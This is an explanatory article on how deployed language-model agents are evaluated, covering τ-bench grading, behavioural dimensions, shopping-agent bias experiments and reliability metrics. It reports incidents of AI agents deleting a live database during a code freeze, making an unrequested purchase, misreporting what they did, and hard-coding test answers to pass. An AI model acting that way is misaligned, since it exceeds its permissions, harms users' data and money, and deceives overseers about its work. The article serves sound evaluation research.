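# Behavioural dimensions, test coverage and decision quality in the evaluation of deployed language-model agents

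## Deployed agents and how they are tested

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Deployed agents act on real systems, where they may change a booking, edit code, send an email or spend a customer's money. Evaluators usually give an agent a set of tasks and count how many it completes, but this count shows little about how the agent did the work. An agent can break a rule while completing a task, and a failed attempt may do anything from wasting a minute of a user's time to destroying a company's database. Evaluators therefore also score several properties of how an agent acts, check whether their tests include situations in which each property can be observed, and judge individual decisions, some of which have no agreed right answer.

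### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness gives the model its instructions and the conversation so far, runs the tool calls the model writes, returns the results, stores the agent's memory and enforces limits such as a maximum number of steps. A tool is a function the model can call by name, for example to search for a flight or run a command. The environment is whatever the tools reach, such as a database, a file system or a website, and the people the agent talks to.

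*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent and its environment as a feedback loop. The agent observes its environment and takes an action, which changes what it observes next. This sometimes repeats for hundreds of steps. If the agent misreads an instruction at the start, the damage may not be visible until much later, which makes it hard to tell which step caused it.

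A model and its harness also fail together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating both at once. The same model in a harness that blocks deletions is, for testing purposes, a different agent.

### The parts of a test

A task fixes a starting state of the environment, a request, and a criterion of success. One attempt at it is a run. Because language models pick their words partly at random, two runs of the same task can differ, so testers often repeat them. The full record of a run is its trajectory: the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned, and the final state, often with the model's written reasoning too. A grader then turns the run into a score. A collection of tasks with their environments and graders makes a test suite, and if $r_i$ is 1 when run $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the success rate over $N$ runs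 is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

A grader can be code, a judge model or a person. Code inspects the final state or searches the trajectory for a particular call. A judge model is a language model that assesses the trajectory against written criteria. Human graders are slow and expensive, and testers use their verdicts to calibrate the judge models. Anthropic sketches a test for a customer-refund request that uses both code and a judge model. Code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund has gone through, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and took at most ten turns. The judge model rates whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

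Some graders inspect the environment because an agent's own report is poor evidence that it completed the task. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

### An airline agent at work

An airline customer-service agent has all of these parts at a manageable size. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of such an agent, and researchers still use its successors. The agent can look up, make and cancel bookings, rebook passengers, issue refunds, and escalate to a human colleague. The simulated airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. Six of the agent's thirteen tools change the database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), other recent tests of conversational agents share this structure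 of tools, database, policy and simulated user.

The policy is a written document of rules on payment, baggage, changes and cancellations, some of which depend on the customer's membership tier and cabin class. The tools enforce a few of these rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as those that determine how many bags a customer must pay for. The rules are unusual enough that the agent cannot rely on common sense instead. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On a companion set of retail tasks, which have simpler rules, it fell by only 4.4 percentage points.

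In one of their example trajectories, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and then propose what the policy does allow, which is cancelling the ticket and booking another. The following example shows how such a run might go, using invented names and prices. It assumes that any customer can cancel within a day of booking for a full refund.

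Ana Ruiz wants to move her Friday flight from Boston to Denver to Saturday. The agent cannot see the database directly, so it asks for her customer number. It calls `get_user_details`, which returns her profile, saved cards and reservation numbers, and then `get_reservation_details`, which returns a $120 basic economy ticket bought yesterday evening. The tool `update_reservation_flights` could make the change Ruiz wants, and if it does not check the fare class, only the agent's reading of the policy prevents the change. The agent declines, explains why, and calls `search_direct_flight` for Saturday, which returns a seat at $145. It offers to cancel the old ticket and book the new one, for $25 more in total.

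Ruiz asks which card the airline will charge. The agent lists the flight, the price and the card and asks her to confirm. Once she confirms, it calls `cancel_reservation` and `book_reservation`, the only calls in the run that alter the database. It tells her that both went through, and the conversation ends.

The grader now compares the final database with the answer key, the recorded correct result. In τ-bench the score of a run is

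$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} .$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the key. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the key requires, here perhaps the figure 25. Each factor is otherwise 0, so a run passes only if both are 1. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) still applies this kind of exact matching to 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor benchmark.

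The method is objective and needs few resources, but it measures almost nothing described in the two paragraphs about Ruiz. An agent that cancelled her ticket without waiting for her answer would leave the database in the same state and also score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass their own grader after processing a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. An agent could also pass after browsing the records of five other passengers, since looking something up doesn't change the database. Scores of 0 also group together very different behaviour. An agent scores 0 if it handled everything properly but quoted $35 instead of $25, or if it cancelled the old ticket before discovering that Saturday was full.

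A success rate gives every failure the same weight, so understanding what lies behind a score requires reading trajectories. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed GPT-4o runs in the retail set and found that a little over half involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information to the customer. A quarter came from misunderstanding the rules and making the wrong kind of call. In most of the rest, the agent had done only part of what the customer asked.

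Success rates have risen since then. GPT-4o passed 35.2% of the airline runs in the main 2024 experiments. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model providers, publishes its own *τ²-Bench* runs, and the leading model on its page scored 80.0% on 20 November 2026. An airline cannot tell from this figure whether the remaining fifth consists of misquoted prices or stranded passengers. Developers have a similar problem. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), by Mullen and Gunderman, two engineers at Google, describes teams that see a composite benchmark score move by a few points and do not know why.

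### Two failures in deployment

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibited changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and says eleven warnings in capital letters preceded it. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, which he recovered himself. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that also reverses changes to the database.

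Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The reason for it is less clear. Press reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, but the same model generated that explanation under questioning, and its answer about the rollback gives reason to doubt it. SaaStr also reports that a single database served both testing and live use, so an agent working on a draft could destroy live data. Replit's remedies were therefore changes to the harness and the environment. It separated the two databases, improved the rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

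The other case involved Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to use a web browser on its user's behalf. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to the delivery service Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card, and bought a dozen for $13.19, which came to $31.43 with fees and a tip. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything. He learned of the purchase from his credit card app, and Operator afterwards reported the wrong total, $19.68. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which were supposed to require the user's confirmation before any purchase.

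Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite both incidents as cases where agents that had looked capable in internal assessments failed in deployment. They conclude that an average success rate does not show whether a failure was a harmless formatting error or the deletion of files, or whether an agent fails on predictable tasks or at random. Another test in Fowler's column illustrates the first problem. Operator looked for a cheaper internet plan and reported one at $13 a month, but it had overlooked a minus sign, and the plan cost $13 *less* than his current one. Fowler noticed, asked for the full price, and got the right total. A grader that marked Operator's first answer would count the internet plan and the eggs as one failure each.

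But OpenAI knew more than that the agent "looked capable". The *Operator System Card* (2025), published with the release, reports tests of this behaviour. Without its safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 prompts that resembled likely everyday uses. Eight were easy to undo. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI then trained the model to ask before consequential actions and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for a confirmation, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

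An 8% miss rate means the agent failed to ask for confirmation about once in every twelve or thirteen times it should have. If real use resembled the test, unconfirmed purchases or emails were bound to turn up within days of release, and Fowler's egg purchase is about what one would expect from the published rate. The success rate would have hidden the problem, but the separate confirmation score showed it in advance. That score is an average over 20 categories, so it does not show whether the misses involved purchases or calendar entries. OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model with further training on when to confirm and when to refuse.

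### What a better test would have to settle

If the airline wants more than a success rate, it has to decide which properties of the agent's behaviour to score. Obvious candidates include asking before cancelling a ticket, keeping out of other passengers' records, reporting truthfully what it has done, and escalating when it cannot handle a request. The list could be very long, and some entries will overlap or turn out to measure the same thing as the success rate. The airline cannot derive the list from the final state because, as Cherep, Singh and Maes argue in *Position* (2026), very different behaviour can lead to the same outcome.

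The airline also needs to know whether its tests cover the properties it has chosen. If no simulated customer ever says "stop, leave my booking as it is", a perfect score does not show whether the agent would obey. Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction of that sort, and a test suite without standing prohibitions cannot detect an agent that ignores them. Conventional software testing has established measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a program. Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard exists for agents, and that developers rely on project-specific judgements instead.

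The last problem is how to score a decision when the correct answer is unknown. τ-bench avoids this by using customer scripts that were revised until only one final database state seemed possible. Even so, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a revised version from an agent-testing project at Princeton University, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The other 24 had problems such as ambiguous requests, incorrect passenger details, or answer keys that required the agent to break policy by cancelling flights. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the latest version from the company behind the original, also corrects expected actions in the older tasks.

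A careful enough editor can fix errors like these, but a case Anthropic reports from τ²-bench is harder to resolve. Its model Claude Opus 4.5, while handling a flight booking, used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the one in the answer key. The grader marked the run as a failure. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the customer, but the airline might well consider it a failure too.

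## What makes something a behavioural dimension

A behavioural dimension is a property of how an agent acts that can differ between two agents with the same success rate. The airline could list anything from whether the agent asks before a cancellation to how many commas it uses in its messages. Even the comma count meets this definition, so the airline needs a reason to measure anything besides success and a way to choose which properties are worth measuring.

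Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, define behaviour as patterns of action that arise from an agent's interactions with its environment. The description of a behavioural dimension therefore has to include the kind of situation it applies to. For example, "careful" is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether an agent asks before cancelling a ticket.

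### Metrics, domains, capabilities and causes of failure

A metric is a formula that turns recorded runs into a number, and the dimension is what testers want that number to measure. OpenAI's 92% confirmation rate for Operator is a metric, and the dimension is asking before consequential actions. A tester could also measure that dimension by counting unconfirmed purchases per thousand sessions, which might rank agents differently. Social scientists call the underlying quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their standards to language models. Different measures of one construct should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should not duplicate each other (discriminant validity). If two measures of caution put ten agents in unrelated orders, at least one of the measures is capturing something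 other than caution.

A task domain is the kind of work an agent does, such as airline service or coding. Testers can draw false conclusions if they confuse the work with how the agent does it. For instance, coding agents seem to take more steps when they fail, but *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) suggests that this is partly because hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. Among agents working on the same task, those that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

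Most behavioural dimensions concern an agent's propensity, or what it tends to do, rather than its capability, or what it can do when it tries. An experiment in *DetourBench* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. Models worked on problems in which one available action opened a useful view of the data, and a sentence in the starting material pointed this out. Removing only that sentence cut use of the view by 63 percentage points and the success rate by 41, although the view was still available.

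A cause of failure explains why a run went wrong, and it may lie outside the agent. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of the language models inside telephone agents, describes a caller who wants a courier to change a delivery date. Speech recognition gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The agent sends the request with the wrong number before the caller has agreed to the new date, gets an error back, and tells the caller that everything is confirmed. The wrong digit is a cause of failure from outside the agent, whereas acting before the caller agreed is behaviour, which could also occur on a call that ends well.

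### The identification argument

In statistics, data identify a quantity if they fix its value. Cherep, Singh and Maes use this idea to state what a success rate leaves open. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed. A metric $M$ gives each policy a score, such as its success rate.
2. The evaluator cares about a property $\phi$ of the policy, such as its robustness or its strategy, which $M$ does not measure directly.
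3. There are two policies with equal scores that differ in this property: $M(\pi_1) = M(\pi_2)$ but $\phi(\pi_1) \neq \phi(\pi_2)$.
4. The score therefore does not fix the property, so $M$ does not identify $\phi$.
5. To tell the policies apart, the evaluator needs a further test $B$, computed from trajectories, for which

$$\phi(\pi_1) \neq \phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi_1) \neq B(\pi_2).$$

The fourth step follows from the definition of identification, and one pair of policies is enough to establish it. The fifth step is less certain, because a better outcome score might distinguish the two policies without trajectories.

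The debugging scenario in the same paper has this weakness. Two agents must fix a bug, and $M$ is 1 if the code passes all the unit tests provided. One agent hard-codes answers for the failing cases, while the other identifies the broader class of bug and repairs the algorithm. Suppose the code charges the wrong baggage fee for three bags. The first agent adds a line that returns $70 whenever there are three bags, and the second corrects the formula. Both score 1. Cherep and colleagues propose examining the edits, for instance their size and the complexity of the control structure. But they acknowledge that the difference is visible in the finished code, and one more unit test, with four bags, would also expose the hard-coded answer. $M$ was too weak in this scenario, and a stronger test of the code would be an adequate remedy.

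In their customer-service scenario, a better outcome score is harder to find. The agent must resolve a complaint within five minutes, and $M$ is 1 if the customer then gives a "satisfied" rating. One agent asks questions, acknowledges the customer's frustration and works out a solution. The other offers a full refund straight away. Both customers are satisfied, so both agents get $M = 1$, but the second agent may encourage people to complain for the money, and the airline might need months to see that in its accounts. The proposed test varies the difficulty of the complaint and counts the turns. In an invented example, the first agent takes three turns over a misspelt name and nine over a missed connection, and the second takes two over each. If $B$ is the number of turns for the hard complaint minus the number for the easy one, the agents score 6 and 0.

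A third agent that gets confused by hard complaints might also go from three turns to nine. It would score 6 without engaging with the customer, and the implication in the last step would fail. The tester would need another measure, such as whether the agent's questions are relevant to the complaint. The formal condition also allows some useless tests. For example, the complete text of every trajectory differs between almost any two agents, so it satisfies the implication without showing which agents share the property. A useful $B$ should also give similar values to agents that are alike in $\phi$.

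The strongest reason to evaluate trajectories is that some behaviour, such as browsing other passengers' records, leaves no trace in the final state, so checking the bookings afterwards will not reveal it.

### Equal success reached by different behaviour

Coding agents supply the most data on whether real agents form such pairs. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 trajectories. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness with different models and had success rates within one percentage point on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code, and the number of times the agent ran tests. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. Since one agent also varies from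 run to run, they compared random halves of the same agent's runs as a control. Only 0.78% of those splits differed on three or more measures.

Two agents with equal totals may have solved different tasks, so comparing them on individual tasks is stricter. On one task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five runs, but Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. This difference alone doesn't make either workflow better, because the extra tests might catch a mistake that matters later or might only add cost. Badertdinov and Golubev leave the relation to cost for future work.

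*AgentLens* (2026) rates the process, and classed 122 of 1,136 successful coding runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", meaning that a weak process happened to produce a correct patch. In the *DetourBench* experiment, the same model behaved differently on the same problem even when it succeeded both times. Across 176 pairs of runs that succeeded both with and without the helpful sentence, removing it raised the number of reads outside the task's scope from 0.91 to 2.72 per run. That difference would matter to a company with confidential files, but the success rate doesn't show it, because it is 100% for those pairs in both conditions.

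### Objections and replies

Cherep and colleagues argue that even an evaluator who cares only about results has to predict them in conditions that the test did not include, and that the process is often the best evidence for doing so. They treat this as separate from the moral question of whether a method is only as good as its results. They cite 2023 work on walking robots by Raffin and colleagues, in which a simple controller that follows a fixed rhythm and uses no sensor data was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got sharply worse and the simple one kept working. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the benchmark scores, but anyone who knew how the two kinds of controller worked could have expected it.

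This reply covers only behaviour that predicts later results, and someone has to demonstrate that link for each dimension. Passenger privacy doesn't depend on such a demonstration. An evaluator who counts reading strangers' records as a bad outcome in itself can still hold that only outcomes matter, but needs the trajectory to find out whether the agent read them.

Some researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) argue that a sufficiently well-designed reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. Cherep and colleagues answer that this is a claim about learning, not evaluation. A reward may well produce a good agent, but the total reward an agent earns does not show how it behaves or whether it will behave the same way when its surroundings change. Developers also can't use that total to check whether they designed the reward well, because an agent can score highly on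 a badly designed reward too.

A more practical proposal is to report several outcome scores together, such as success, cost, time and customer satisfaction. Cherep and colleagues point out that the same argument applies when a vector of scores replaces $M$, since two agents can match on every score and still follow different strategies. Evaluators also have to notice a property and find a way to measure it before they can add it to the vector, and they use behavioural tests to do this.

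The proposal is partly right. Each extra score distinguishes some pairs of agents that the other scores do not. If one score is the share of cancellations that the agent confirmed first, the vector already contains a behavioural test, and the two sides disagree mostly about names. They disagree in substance about vectors made up entirely of final results, and the passenger records are a clear counterexample to the proposal in that case.

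### What drives a shopping agent's choice

Some properties show up only when the tester changes the environment and checks whether the agent's choice changes with it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for doing this, ABxLab, which intercepts web pages and alters them before the agent reads them. In tests on a simulated online shop, each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and was told to add the best product to the cart. A run ended when the agent added a product or after ten actions. Either choice would count as a success under a completion score.

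The two products came from the same category, with customer ratings within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale and prices within 50%. The experimenters wrote ten short nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick. They tested each nudge on 50 product pairs, showing each pair with no nudge, with the nudge on the first product, and with the nudge on the second, for a total of 1,500 configurations. In a second version they chose pairs with equal ratings, and in a third they also made the prices equal. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Thirty people split the same 1,500 choices between the original pairs, making 50 each.

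The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of choosing a product when it has the feature in the column heading. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, equal ratings | Nudged | Nudged, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (−9.2) | 46.7 | 32.5 | (20.4) | 37.2 | 55.9 |
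| Llama 4 Maverick | (5.2) | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | (1.4) | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (1.3) | (0.5) | (0.0) |
| People | (4.0) | (5.0) | (9.4) | – | 9.9 | – |

GPT-5 mostly chose by rating. When the ratings were equal it chose by price, and when the prices were equal too, the nudge had its largest effect. Several models share this pattern, which Cherep and colleagues interpret as a simple ordered rule. The size of a difference also mattered little. In a further experiment with six models, even a 100% price gap had only a modest effect. GPT-4.1 Nano, by contrast, almost always chose the first product it saw. A test that only checked whether the agent put a product in the cart would give both models full marks.

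The experimenters describe the agents as strongly biased, which seems fair for the order effect, since the order of two tabs carries no information about the products. The description fits the nudges less clearly, because "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is worth money and an expert recommendation is a sensible way to choose between two products with the same price and rating. The comparison with people also needs some care, because the different tastes of thirty people partly cancel out in an average, which doesn't happen with repeated runs of one model, most of them at a setting that reduces randomness. The large effects are still real properties of these agents, and the randomised design makes it possible to identify their causes. A trajectory in which an agent buys the nudged headphones would not show on its own whether the nudge made any difference.

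### Criteria for a useful dimension

The identification argument supplies most of the criteria for a useful dimension. Agents with equal success rates must differ on it, or the success rate would already be enough. A tester must be able to observe it in ordinary trajectories or by altering the environment. Because $\phi$ is a property of the agent's policy rather than of any single task, it should also hold across the contexts in which the agent will work. These criteria do not exclude comma use, so a useful dimension should also affect somebody's decision about whether or how to deploy the agent.

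A proposed behavioural dimension may only measure success under another name, in which case it can't support a claim that agents behave differently. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) proposes six dimensions and tests them on seven models. The dimensions computed from final answers or their correctness correlate fairly strongly with each other, so reporting all six gives fewer than six separate findings.

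Testers can observe a behaviour only if the agent has an opportunity to show it. If no caller's words arrive garbled, a tester can't learn how the agent handles garbled words, and Mishra and colleagues mark that item "not applicable" instead of passed or failed. Testers also need a reliable way to label actions. Badertdinov and Golubev sorted actions by fixed rules and checked 500 of them against labels on which at least five of six language models agreed. The rules matched 82.4% of the labels for the main type of action but only 68.8% for the type of file change, so comparisons that depend on the type of file change are weaker.

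Persistence across contexts is the hardest requirement to meet. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports separate shopping experiments with eight products in a grid, in which GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. In the two-tab experiments, with ratings and prices equal, GPT-4.1 was 13.6 points *less* likely to choose the product it saw first. "Changes its choice with the position of the product" therefore describes GPT-4.1 better than "prefers whatever comes first", because it fits both experiments. Allouah and colleagues also found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so even a well-measured result may not hold for a new version of the model. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of those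 recommendations almost disappeared. The airline needs a property that persists across the customers, requests and instructions its own agent will meet, even if it varies elsewhere.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, turned several of these requirements into statistics. They computed 318 features, such as how often an agent plans or which kinds of words it uses, on 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, and adjusted them for task and harness. To check stability, they split each model's runs on each kind of task into random halves and correlated the averages of the halves. With $r$ as that correlation, a feature passed if

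$$\frac{2r}{1+r} \geq 0.7 ,$$

where the formula corrects for the halves being smaller than the full set. This left 179 features. They then kept the 118 whose differences between models carried over from one kind of task to another, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. Last, they required that differences between models account for at least a tenth of the remaining variance:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} \geq 0.10 .$$

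Seventy-nine features passed. The thresholds are lenient, since a feature can qualify even if nine-tenths of its variance is between runs of the same model. Such a feature is useful for comparing averages over many runs but is little help in predicting what an agent will do on its next run.

Zhao and colleagues grouped the surviving features into six broader traits. One is "planful", which means stating the next step at almost every turn, and its correlation with success is 0.38. Success accounts for about 14% of the variation in planning ($0.38^2 \approx 0.14$), so the trait measures more than success. Another trait is "talkative", which means writing in full sentences instead of terse notes, and its correlation with success is zero. It is statistically sound as a dimension, but statistical tests can't determine whether it matters for a particular use. An airline whose agent talks to passengers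 may care about it, but a company whose agent repairs code overnight probably won't.

### A doubtful candidate: similar steps on every run

Rabanser and colleagues' account of reliability includes whether an agent takes similar steps each time it does the same task, because varying sequences of actions make compliance harder to audit and change the ways an agent can fail. Agents that succeed equally often can differ on this. One airline agent might rebook Ana Ruiz correctly ten times out of ten with the same six tool calls, while another might succeed just as often with a different sequence each time. A tester can observe the difference by repeating the task, as long as the labels for actions are coarse enough that two ways of opening the same file count as one step.

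Consistency is harder to interpret when the task changes. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates the same measure of consistency within single tasks and over all of an agent's tasks together, and the two results should be interpreted differently. A customer-service agent that refunds everyone immediately is extremely consistent, but Cherep, Singh and Maes treat this sameness across different complaints as a sign that an agent is following a script.

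Even within one task, the desirable direction depends on the work. A bank that must explain each loan decision to a regulator may want little variation, while an advertising agency that asks for ten slogans would not want ten runs to repeat the same search and produce the same draft. For complex coding tasks, Mullen and Gunderman advise against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

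Similarity of steps therefore qualifies as a dimension for some deployments, but an evaluator should not add it to a general score that always treats more similarity as better. Often the auditor is concerned only with the order of a few steps. The airline needs its agent to check the customer's identity before opening a booking and to get a clear yes before cancelling one. It can test for those two orderings directly and let the agent search for flights in any order.

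## Reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of failure

Rabanser and colleagues treat similarity of steps as one part of reliability, which they divide into four dimensions: consistency (whether an agent gives the same results when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with small disturbances), predictability (whether its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong), and safety (how much harm it does). They define 12 metrics for these dimensions and apply them to 15 models.

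### What the dimensions take from older industries

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. A pump maker can estimate this because people agree on what a failed pump is, and it knows how long and in what conditions its pumps run. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents don't yet fit this definition. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people can disagree about whether it failed. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and the software around it changes while it is in use.

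The four dimensions reflect concerns that recur in safety practice across aviation, nuclear power, cars, rail and process control. Consistency is modelled on aviation standards that require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and on the requirement that reactor safety systems respond within tight time limits. Robustness corresponds to testing aircraft equipment in extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, and to an automotive standard for failures that occur when every component works as designed but a sensor reaches its limits. The precedent for predictability is nuclear risk assessment, which models thousands of ways a plant can fail and estimates their probabilities. Safety, which concerns the severity of failures, follows the rule that worse failures must be rarer. Aircraft certification, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight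 hours.

Rabanser and colleagues took their questions from these industries but chose the formulas themselves, and they acknowledge that other choices are possible. They left out availability and maintainability, which engineers often group with reliability, because those depend mainly on the servers rather than the agent's behaviour. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean breaches of operating rules and the resulting harm, and do not cover deliberate attacks on the agent.

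| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of one task |
| | Trajectory, distribution | How often each type of action occurs in each run |
| | Trajectory, sequence | The order of actions in each run |
| | Resource | Cost, time and calls across runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Success with and without tool errors |
| | Environment | Success before and after changes of data format |
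| | Prompt | Success before and after rewording the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against actual success |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes against confidence in failures |
| | Brier score | Squared error of the stated confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs with no rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

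### Consistency and pass^k

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs on task $t$ that succeed, the score for that task is

$$c_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2 ,$$

and outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of these scores over all tasks.

Five successes in five runs score 1. Four successes score $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and three score $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, so a single failure in five runs lowers the score by nearly two-thirds. Zero successes score $(0 - 1)^2 = 1$. An agent that always fails therefore gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the success rate.

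A related measure, pass^k, combines success and consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench as the probability that $k$ runs of a task all succeed. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If runs succeed independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k ,$$

and testers average the results over tasks.

Suppose two agents both have a success rate of 60%. One always succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40. The other has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. For the first agent, the average chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task (pass^5) and the average chance of succeeding on at least one of five (pass@5) are both 60%. For the second, pass^5 is 8% and pass@5 is 99%. An operator could keep the first agent away from the 40 tasks it fails, but can't do the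 same with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any task. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 retail tests, GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25%.

Testing with few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. With $K$ runs, $2\hat p - 1$ has average $2p - 1$ and variance $4p(1-p)/K$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K} .$$

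An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0, but its measured score averages 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three. Rabanser and colleagues' preprint instead understated outcome consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, an error in the original formula gave every task with mixed outcomes a score of 0, so four successes in five counted the same as three. The preprint's outcome-consistency figures therefore can't be compared with the final ones.

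Trajectory consistency has two versions because two runs can contain the same actions in a different order. The distributional version counts how often each type of action occurs in each run, and subtracts from 1 the average distance between those frequencies (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). The sequential version counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of actions into the other, divides that by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Ana Ruiz's agent made five calls, ending with a cancellation and a new booking. If a second run makes the same five calls but books before it cancels, the distributional score is 1, but the sequential score is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$ because two substitutions are needed. The order matters because Ruiz loses her seat if the agent cancels first and the booking then fails.

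Resource consistency is $\exp(-\overline{\text{CV}})$, where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean, and the bar denotes an average over types of resource. If the average CV is 20%, the score is about 0.82.

### Robustness

All three robustness metrics divide the success rate under a disturbance by the normal success rate:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\, 1\right).$$

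Robustness is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the success rate without it, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under a disturbance. It is uninformative for weak agents, because they have little success to lose. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only 20.5% of runs on the verified airline tasks, but Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it a robustness of 0.98.

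### Predictability

After each task, the experimenters asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its work was correct. Calibration compares these answers with results. The tester groups runs by stated confidence and, in each group $b$ of $n_b$ runs, takes the gap between the average confidence $\bar c_b$ and the success rate $\bar y_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert .$$

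Calibration can be perfect and still useless for deciding which cases a person should check. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% on every task has a calibration of 1, but it gives no hint of where the failures are. Discrimination measures that. It is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, and 0.5 is what guessing would produce. The Brier score covers both properties:

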